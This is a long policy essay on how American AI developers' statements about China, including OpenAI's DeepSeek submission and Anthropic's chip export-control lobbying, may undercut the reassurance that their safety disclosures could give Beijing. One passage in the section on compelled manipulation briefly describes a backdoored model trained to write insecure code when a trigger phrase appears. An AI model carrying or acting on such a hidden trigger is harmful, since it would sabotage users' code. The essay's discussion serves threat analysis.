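# How American AI companies' rhetoric about China affects the reassurance their safety disclosures could give

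## Reassurance between states and why company statements can matter to it

American frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable available, publish extensively on the dangers of those models. Many also take a side in the rivalry between the United States and China, sometimes in the same document. After a House hearing in June 2025, Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, sent Congress written answers. The answers describe an agreement that lets CAISI, a U.S. government testing body, examine Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. They link to a system card (a public report on a model's risks and test results) and to the company's announcement of models for U.S. national-security customers. A section headed "The contrast between U.S. and Chinese approaches to AI" follows. In the same months, Anthropic was urging the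 U.S. government to tighten the export controls that keep advanced AI chips out of China.

A Chinese official reading those answers would learn that an American developer looks for dangers in its own models and lets the US government look for them too. They would also learn that the developer sells to American security agencies and, from the newspapers, that it wants China to have fewer chips. Safety disclosures like the system card could help reassure a foreign government, but geopolitical advocacy, meaning public statements, lobbying or sales rules that take a side between states, could undo that effect.

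Reassurance means convincing another state that one does not intend to exploit its restraint. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attempted it during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. While offering to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he told President Kennedy that Moscow knew it could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no reason to strike first. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the episode to show why a state that wants cooperation must also calm the other side's fear of exploitation. The essay also explains why that fear is so persistent.

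### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid a German port, cut off German trade or isolate German colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that British naval superiority did not threaten Germany as German superiority would threaten Britain, since no victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. But Jervis points out that the Germans knew their colonies and trade were still vulnerable.

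Two states that both want peace can end up armed against each other, and Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to show how. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and those who stayed get nothing. Every hunter prefers the shared stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to.

Suppose two hunters each choose between staying to hunt a stag and leaving to chase a rabbit. Each hunter scores 4 for sharing the stag, 3 for taking a rabbit while the other waits, 2 when both chase rabbits and 1 for waiting alone. If *p* is the probability that the other hunter stays, the expected score is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for staying and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for leaving. Staying is better only when *p* exceeds one half. If a hunter left waiting alone would starve, and that outcome scores −7 instead of 1, *p* must exceed 0.9.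 The numbers are illustrative, but the ranking of outcomes comes from Jervis, who also argues that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the dilemma.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the fear that the United States might gain such a lead in AI that it could threaten other countries' survival. This fear would push a government towards the starving hunter's position. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could ever give a country such power, but a government can act on the fear anyway. At the extreme, they worry that this could lead to preventive war.

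Reassurance also fails when leaders cannot imagine that anyone would fear them. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Senator Tom Connally likened the treaty to a law against burglary, which troubles only burglars. Jervis argues that leaders who think this way assume the other side knows their arms are defensive, so they read every objection as proof that the other side is aggressive. American defenders of chip controls can make this mistake, and so can Chinese officials defending their own programs.

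States can also make the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis writes that the resulting conciliatory policy "helped destroy Europe". Rosato (2026) is more pessimistic still, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If that is right, Beijing will discount whatever American companies publish, and there is little reassurance for their advocacy to undermine.

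### Cheap talk and costly signals

Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald, explaining British naval policy to the Japanese, said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." He may have meant it, but a British government that planned to bully Japan could have said the same, so the statement gave the Japanese little evidence of British intentions. Such a statement is called cheap talk, because its sender can make it without sacrifice whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that a sender with other intentions would not imitate, because doing so would mean giving up too much.

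Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying up front for something like a troop mobilization, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) observes that a mobilization can do both, because it costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war.

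Mobilizing troops shows resolve, which is the wrong signal for a state that wants to calm its rival. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models when costly signals can reassure. Its central result is that trustworthy players can use them to reassure others if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, noted how little empirical work there was on reassurance between states.

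Safety disclosures do not easily meet Kydd's condition. Any developer that fears lawsuits, regulators or terrorists has good reason to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, and some reason to publish the results, even if its government is bent on dominating China. The disclosure may therefore persuade a foreign reader that the company is careful, but it is very little evidence of what Washington would do with a large lead. It probably does more to ease the worry that an American model will cause an accident or help a terrorist, because both governments want to prevent that.

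States can sometimes signal their motives better through their choice of weapons. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when defensive arms differ from offensive ones and neither has the advantage. But *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, argues that AI makes another state's intentions difficult to discern because developers' general-purpose models are cheap to repurpose from civilian to military use.

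Reassurance is also harder because a signal sent today reflects only the current government and its constraints. Patell and Guest expect an adversary to wonder how a later government would behave once AI had removed those constraints, when a penalty that looks large now might seem trivial. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain by it.

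Some theorists think talk is more informative than this. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) present a formal model in which states reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative. Earlier work assumed that a hostile state could stay polite without giving anything up, and so treated the absence of hostile language as uninformative. Yoder and Spaniel dispute that assumption. If their argument also applies to companies, hostile language from a prominent developer would matter even when it changed no policy.

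Jervis advised a state that wants cooperation to play down what it could gain by exploiting the other side. A company that tells Congress how decisive an American lead would be draws attention to that gain. Such a statement can act as a counter-signal, one that makes a foreign reader judge intentions to be more hostile.

### Why companies enter an exchange between states

No company can promise that the United States will show restraint. But developers build the models and run the tests, so they have information about capabilities inside the country that officials may lack. They can also influence policy. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends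 mixed signals* (2026).

Foreign governments may also take an American company's statements as a sign of what the US government thinks. The Pentagon buys from these firms, and Patell and Guest cite awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that these ties may grow closer, and that adversaries may believe in close links even where few exist. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. It was built by DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao, according to which Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power.

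American AI companies sometimes cooperate with the government and sometimes clash with it, so an observer in Beijing would struggle to tell whether a company is repeating official thinking, trying to change it or defying it. Three days after the executive order, a national security directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some policy experts link the directive to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request.

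Firms can add to a government's credibility as well as benefit from it. The 2012 article *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* modeled market actors who face intense competition and make costly adjustments because they expect two countries to cooperate. If the adjustments are costly enough, a well-meaning leader can become credible just by announcing an intention to cooperate. Conversely, firms that spend heavily to prepare for a long rivalry presumably make their government's friendly statements harder to believe.

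### What researchers proposed in 2023

Before most of the advocacy discussed here, two groups of researchers had considered how companies could reduce mistrust. One group started from confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or information exchange meant to reduce mistrust and miscalculation between states. For example, Cold War governments set up direct lines for nuclear crises and invited foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack.

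OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on adapting the idea to AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported its proposals. The participants, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, suggested:

- crisis hotlines
- the sharing of incident reports
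- system cards and similar transparency documents
- watermarks and other records of where content came from
- collaborative red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model
- table-top exercises that rehearse a crisis
- the sharing of datasets and evaluations

A company can publish a system card by itself. Shoker and colleagues found the idea attractive because a card can describe what a model does without giving away the research needed to copy it. But outsiders often cannot access the model to verify what the card says, and in international security an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Shoker and colleagues therefore wanted collaborative red teaming alongside the cards.

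They also acknowledged that countries that are behind may think such measures put them at a further disadvantage, and noted in passing that export controls are not necessarily confidence-building measures. A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. The Chinese military refused a call from the U.S. defense secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

Longer system cards have not solved the verification problem. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a 244-page system card that Anthropic published on April 7, 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public because it judged the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous, and it gave access only to selected technology partners. A laboratory in Beijing could have read the whole card but would have had no ordinary way to check the results.

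The other group, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and counted companies among the senders. It used four mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Two are Fearon's: tying hands, as when a company publicly commits to testing its models, and sunk costs, such as large investments in testing facilities. The other two are installment costs, which the sender keeps incurring in the future, as with sustained verification, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front and can recover over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

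One of the paper's case studies covered the release of language models. It credited Anthropic with an installment cost because the company gave up possible revenue by holding back its Claude chatbot until another company had released something comparable. It rated the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 as a less successful signal, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had appeared to set off a rush among competitors. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. In this case a company's other conduct overshadowed its disclosure, although the case study was about norms inside the industry and did not measure any foreign government's reaction.

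CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, that some signals are unintentional, and that signals sent together can contradict one another. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* calls the pairing of public and private messages a potentially powerful signal. The pairing can also undermine reassurance. If a government and its leading developers both talk about beating China, a Chinese reader has more reason to believe them than if only one did.

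The two questions about each case of advocacy since 2025 are therefore whether the disclosures reassured anyone and whether the advocacy undid that reassurance. Chinese attention to the disclosures is easy to find. For example, a page from Fudan University in Shanghai relays Anthropic's figures on how much of its code Claude now writes, but reporting a company's figures accurately does not show trust in the company's country. Evidence of reassurance would be a Chinese official or adviser citing a disclosure as a reason to expect American restraint. Evidence that advocacy undid it would be a later change in what such people said or did that Washington's actions in the same months could not explain equally well.

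## OpenAI's 2025 submission calling DeepSeek state-controlled

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. The official record lists 10,068 responses. OpenAI's response, Lehane (2025), is fifteen pages of proposals from Christopher Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs. It calls the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled".

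Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Lehane said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that OpenAI was reviewing whether DeepSeek had misused the outputs of OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI wrote

On the first page, dated March 13, Lehane writes that the Action Plan can help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had drawn a similar contrast in a 2024 article proposing a coalition of democracies. Lehane defines democratic AI by free competition, the freedom of developers and users to direct their tools, and limits on governments that would use AI to control citizens or coerce other states.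 These standards mostly concern how people and governments behave, and an American agency could fail them. The rest of the submission, however, largely sorts AI by country of origin.

Lehane compares DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, and sees a risk in building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the CCP could compel the company to manipulate them. In the next sentence, Lehane presents state control as a fact, calling DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Lehane adds that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that the company uses this data to train systems for the CCP.

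Lehane links to no source for his claims that DeepSeek is state-subsidized and state-controlled. He does link to a Cisco security evaluation to support his claim that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property. He takes this willingness to reflect the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property, but a test of refusals can only show that a model refuses too little, not why. The more likely explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training.

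The proposed ban comes five pages later and depends on the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days and which sorted countries into three tiers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calls the rule the most comprehensive American attempt so far to regulate worldwide access to AI computing power. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but admit more countries to Tier I, provided they committed to democratic AI principles. China and a few countries aligned with it would form Tier III and be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems".

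Lehane then lists security requirements that could apply to data centers in Tier I countries, including a ban on Chinese-produced equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether he means every Chinese model or only those that do these things. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported a request to ban DeepSeek in governments, militaries and intelligence services, but the submission contains no such request. OpenAI's public summary, posted the same day (OpenAI, 2025), doesn't mention DeepSeek.

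### Who owns DeepSeek

"State-controlled" could mean that the Chinese state owns DeepSeek, funds it, or can give it orders. The evidence is different for each.

The ownership reports don't support calling DeepSeek state-controlled as of March 2025. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 as an offshoot of the research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). DeepSeek refused outside capital until 2026. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* reports that a registry filing in April 2026 put Liang's control at about 84%.

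The state acquired a formal role in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. Tencent and other commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they received no votes. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports one exception, China's state-backed AI investment fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* attributes this detail to a report in The Information that Reuters could not independently verify. The fund put in about 980 million yuan (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), less than 2% of the round. That is far too little to outvote Liang, but a voting investor may learn more and be harder to ignore than its stake suggests.

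State money played a larger part in the second round, which appeared in company registries in November 2026. The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, and state capital reportedly supplied 27% of it (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面*). The investors, who include China Mobile and China Telecom, hold their interest through a platform that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, and 郑 reports that they have no votes. If the 27% figure is right, state investors in this round have a financial interest of a little under 5% in the company. Liang's stake fell to 67.4%.

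Some state investors stayed out because of the structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. If the state already ran the company, it would be strange for state investors to have to accept or refuse Liang's terms. DeepSeek has more state capital than it did when OpenAI wrote its submission, but by ownership it is still a founder-controlled firm.

### Subsidy

The subsidy claim is harder to check because Lehane gives no amount, program or agency. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, flatly denies that DeepSeek is state-subsidized. CIW reports that High-Flyer had funded all of the lab's operations before June 2026. That is good evidence about who funded the lab, but it does not rule out tax relief, cheap electricity or other help that would not appear as an investment.

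The state fund's later investment doesn't settle the matter either. A subsidy gives a company money on better terms than the market would. The fund reportedly got better terms for itself than DeepSeek's private backers did, with voting rights and no five-year ban on selling its stake.

Subsidies would also be weak evidence of state control. In the same submission, Lehane supports tax credits, loans, guarantees and government purchase commitments to get American AI infrastructure built. Few Americans would call OpenAI state-controlled if the US government granted all of them.

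### The power to compel

OpenAI's strongest argument was legal. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police and security agencies lawfully collect data. Both laws apply to DeepSeek even though it is privately owned.

The Internet Governance Project calls this a "tired old argument", because no major breach of U.S. national security attributed to China has relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. Even if that is right about past spying, the legal power remains. The group's distinction between DeepSeek's app and its model is a better point. The app sends users' words to a service based in China, where the authorities can demand them, but people who download R1 and run it on their own computers need not send DeepSeek anything. Lehane lists "freely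 available" among the reasons why users lose their privacy, although running the downloaded model can protect it.

The Huawei comparison has a similar weakness. An equipment supplier often keeps servicing and updating what it has sold, which gives it repeated chances to interfere. DeepSeek has no such access to a copy of R1 on someone else's server. DeepSeek's April 2026 model, V4, does run on Huawei chips, but this supply link is not evidence that the state controls either company.

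But downloading a model does not remove the risk of manipulation. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and every downloaded copy would have the same flaw. The Internet Governance Project offers no response to this risk. OpenAI gave no example of such a flaw in DeepSeek's models, but elsewhere in the submission Lehane asked the government to evaluate foreign models for back doors. That request is sensible, but it would have been more persuasive if the submission had not also passed judgment on DeepSeek.

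OpenAI could have defended the narrower claim that Chinese authorities can demand the user data DeepSeek holds and might order it to alter a model. DeepSeek could answer a claim about its shareholders or funding with documents, but neither it nor any other Chinese developer can change Chinese law. If being subject to that law is the standard, no Chinese company could reassure an American reader, however much it published about its safety tests.

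A Chinese official could apply the same standard to OpenAI. Lehane asked the US government to speed up security clearances for AI companies and to fund projects that train models on classified data. OpenAI could reply that an American company can sue its government, as Anthropic has sued the Pentagon. This is a real difference between the two systems, but it will reassure a reader in Beijing only if that reader expects American judges to restrain their government on national security.

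### What Anthropic and Google asked for

OpenAI's rivals responded to the same call without describing DeepSeek as state-controlled. A week before OpenAI's submission, Anthropic (2025) reported that in its own tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic also said that R1 did not yet have capabilities that mattered directly for national security, and disclosed that its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development.

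The tests of R1 are much better evidence than anything OpenAI offered, although outsiders would need the questions and answers to check them. But Anthropic's requests were no gentler towards China. The company wanted the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to be legal to sell there, and to make adversaries' AI development a top intelligence priority. In its conclusion, Anthropic wrote of "ensuring that America remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". A Chinese official reading both submissions might well worry more about Anthropic's, since losing access to chips would do China more harm than being insulted.

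Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) does not mention DeepSeek and names China only in a passage on patents. Google asks for "balanced" export controls and complains that the diffusion rule would disproportionately burden American cloud providers. It welcomes the administration's goal of global AI dominance and, like OpenAI, warns that the American lead is not assured. Still, the submission shows that a frontier developer could ask for much of what OpenAI wanted, including federal rules that override state AI laws and access to copyrighted training data, without describing a Chinese company as an arm of the state.

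None of the three can easily be credited with changing policy. After the administration published its plan, Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. But the administration had received about ten thousand responses, many of them overlapping, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Just Security compared submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them.

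### The charge of protectionism

The Internet Governance Project reads OpenAI's submission as neo-mercantilism, a policy that uses trade to strengthen the state and favors national companies in return. In its view, "alignment with democratic values" means "using our product". It points out that OpenAI defines democratic AI by free markets and developers' freedom to choose their tools, but asks governments to keep Chinese tools away from those developers.

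The structure of the submission gives the charge some support. Lehane proposes "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", including Huawei chips, in a list of ways to expand market share in Tier I countries. OpenAI also cites China to support requests that have little to do with Chinese models. Fortune (2025) noted that it did so when asking for government adoption of AI and for a copyright exemption. Lehane warned that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* observed that neither company mentioned how free models like R1 could threaten a business that sells access to closed ones.

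The best reply to the critics is that the ban on Chinese models is narrower than they say. The Internet Governance Project describes it as covering all Tier 1 countries, but Lehane lists it among possible requirements for protecting American intellectual property in those countries' data centers. An operator that hosts valuable American models has good reason to be careful about what else runs on its machines. A hidden flaw in a model could also do great damage in a power grid before anyone found it, so a government need not wait for a proven case before restricting unfamiliar models in such systems. These concerns could be valid despite OpenAI's commercial interest.

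The security concerns justify less than OpenAI proposed. A government worried about back doors could test every model meant for sensitive systems, including American ones, and exclude those that fail. Open weights also let other developers fix a model's flaws. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in its own submission that the United States release modified versions of Chinese open models with the hidden censorship removed. The center probably would not have suggested this if it thought Chinese models were dangerous wherever they ran. The security argument is strongest for restrictions on DeepSeek's app and on critical infrastructure, and weakest for worldwide bans presented as a way to win customers.

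### OpenAI's wording in October 2025

Lehane (2025) wrote to the science office again on October 27. The new submission no longer mentions DeepSeek or state control, and it refers to the People's Republic of China rather than the CCP. Lehane's main concern is electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference he calls an "electron gap". He asks for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Readers can check these claims about China, and a Chinese official could accept the figures without accepting any accusation.

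This does not signal a retreat, because OpenAI was answering a different question. The October call was about regulatory reform, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response, Richards (2025), shows. Lehane also links to the March submission without correcting it.

In October, Lehane asked that CAISI, the government's testing body, regularly compare foreign AI systems and that the government publish advisories for its buyers and for operators of critical infrastructure. Published tests would be a better basis for judging DeepSeek than OpenAI's description of it in March as state-controlled. But CAISI would then both examine American models and be the source of official warnings about their Chinese competitors, so Chinese readers would have more reason to doubt its assurances about American models.

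## Company lobbying for chip export controls

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began a campaign for controls on chip exports to China. That March, the company asked the US government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It later made the same case in the Senate and at Davos, and in 2026 it left its trade association over the issue. Export controls were already American policy before the campaign began, so the campaign matters to reassurance only if it changed the rules or what Chinese readers expected of them.

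### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips companies need a license to export to China and how strictly officials judge the applications. Officials reject almost all applications under a presumption of denial, but under case-by-case review they weigh each one and may approve it. BIS sorts chips by technical measures such as total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing speed.

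Developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower chips, or slower links between them, make training longer and more expensive. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei explained how Nvidia had adapted its chips to the export controls. The 2022 controls limited the combination of a chip's computing power and its speed of communication with other chips, so Nvidia gave the H800, a version for China, slower links. Developers soon learned to train models despite the slower links, and the US government closed the loophole in 2023.

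Amodei called the next chip, the H20, unsuitable for training but good for inference, which means running an existing model. But newer reasoning models also rely on inference during part of their training, so he wanted the government to ban H20 exports too.

### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 led many commentators to conclude that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power. In the same week, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important.

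Amodei's argument starts with the cost of training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new technique doubles efficiency, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million. But Amodei says companies spend the savings on training a smarter model, because greater intelligence is worth so much.

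He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, came out roughly a year after the American models people compared it with, and he judged it weaker by an amount that would by itself cut the training cost about in half. Together, these two differences would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train, so it was on trend at best. If so, cheap models don't show that developers will need fewer chips.

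The case for controls then runs as follows:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have those chips. China's own chips will not be competitive soon, so it must get them from abroad.
3. If China gets them, both countries will have such AI. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and might take a commanding lead.
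4. If China does not get them, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep millions of chips out of China.

Amodei had to reconcile this argument with DeepSeek's success, since the company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. He thought some were probably smuggled, but that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands. He wrote that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden, but that a hundred billion is much harder to hide. A Substack post, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, accuses him of contradicting himself by citing smuggled chips and then claiming that the controls work. This is a little unfair, since a policy can let through thousands of chips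 and still block millions. But his standard makes the policy very hard to fault, because it treats a Chinese company's success with few chips as on trend and success with many as a reason to tighten the controls.

The fourth step is the weakest. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. If Chinese companies can keep doing that, the controls determine who gets a capability first, but the lead lasts only months. A year later, Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that the head of Google DeepMind still put China just months behind, so the large lead Amodei hoped for had not appeared. This doesn't refute his argument, because Chinese companies were also renting advanced chips abroad, and nobody knows how far behind they would have been otherwise.

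In a footnote, Amodei writes that China and other authoritarian countries should share in what AI does for science, medicine and quality of life, and that "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." The footnote is attached to the sentence about turning a temporary American lead into a durable advantage, so a Chinese official would read about lasting American superiority before reaching the assurance at the bottom of the page. The assurance is also hard to reconcile with export controls, since the same chips can train a medical model or a military one, and Amodei does not explain how China would receive the benefits. The essay also spells out what the United States could gain from a lead, which Jervis advised states seeking cooperation not to do.

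In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei linked the controls to safety. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own models safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would feel unable to slow down. He added that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The argument is coherent and addresses Americans who worry that regulation would let China win the AI race. It is much less attractive to readers in Beijing, because it makes American caution depend on Chinese weakness. A Chinese reader who believed every word of Anthropic's safety reports would still learn from this argument that the company thinks such care is possible only while China is behind.

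### The Senate testimony and the Davos remark

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for chip export controls before a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably produced a hundred times as many.

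Amodei praised the administration for refusing to sell China Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, and asked it to withhold the slightly older H200 too. He also wanted the US and allied governments to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and stop Chinese companies from renting remote access to computing power abroad. He asked Congress and the administration to consider barring companies headquartered in China from using frontier American models. This last request makes his footnote harder to believe, because if China could neither buy the chips nor use the models, it would get the benefits of AI only indirectly.

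Chhabra's tone was also harsher than that of the essay, in which Amodei said he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. Chhabra said the contest was between systems of government, not peoples, but he told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States and wants "run-the-table dominance". A government that accepts this description has little reason to offer reassurance or look for it.

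In his testimony, Chhabra also used safety disclosures to argue for American products. He said most large American developers publish their tests for dangerous behavior, while leading Chinese laboratories do not commonly do so. He proposed a voluntary allied framework that would urge developers to test models before release and publish system cards. He said "a natural outcome" would be a stronger preference for American models in allied markets.

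The comparison is fair, and a Chinese developer could answer it by publishing more, which is not true of OpenAI's complaint about Chinese law. But Chhabra made it alongside a request to cut off Chinese companies' access to American models. In this testimony, Chhabra used a document that might have reassured a foreign government as a way to win customers from that country's companies.

Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Amodei responded in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, shortly after the government had published the rule. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him calling the sales crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) includes the rest of the sentence, in which he mocked bragging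 that Boeing made the casings. He was apparently criticizing the idea that America wins whenever foreigners buy American technology.

At Davos, Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which overstates the danger. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use and is ready to use on delivery, an H200 is a commercial chip with many civilian uses, and the rule capped how many Nvidia could ship. Amodei had made a better argument in the ChinaTalk interview, that a country with enough chips can keep training new models. Bloomberg's headline about the Davos remarks included the word "crazy", and Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) led with the nuclear weapons comparison.

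### Nvidia and the rest of the industry

Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed the controls throughout. When the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, the company called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia argued that the rule would not improve security and would squander an American advantage by stifling competition.

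Nvidia's main argument against the controls is that they help Huawei. It says every chip America withholds creates demand for a Chinese one, and so helps build the industry that will replace Nvidia. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was probably correct over 10 to 15 years but almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. If AI is about to transform military power, a policy that strengthens Huawei in 2038 could still be worth it. If the transformation comes slowly, Nvidia's argument is much stronger, and the United States will have given up both the market and its influence over Chinese developers.

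Anthropic and Nvidia also quarreled about smuggling. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Fortune reported that Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and said that American firms should focus on innovation. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* adds that Nvidia accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition. Whether or not these stories were true, chips were smuggled on a large scale. *Neue US-Hürden für KI-Chips* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa on finanzen.at, describes a later American indictment alleging that people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers so that the real ones could go to China.

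Most of the industry has been closer to Nvidia than to Anthropic. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove three bills from the annual defense policy bill. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, describes them:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and wait for a review, before approving licenses to sell sensitive chips to adversaries.
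- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips, to counter smuggling.

Anthropic supported all three and left ITI over the letter. Nvidia and its competitor AMD also lobbied the White House against the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

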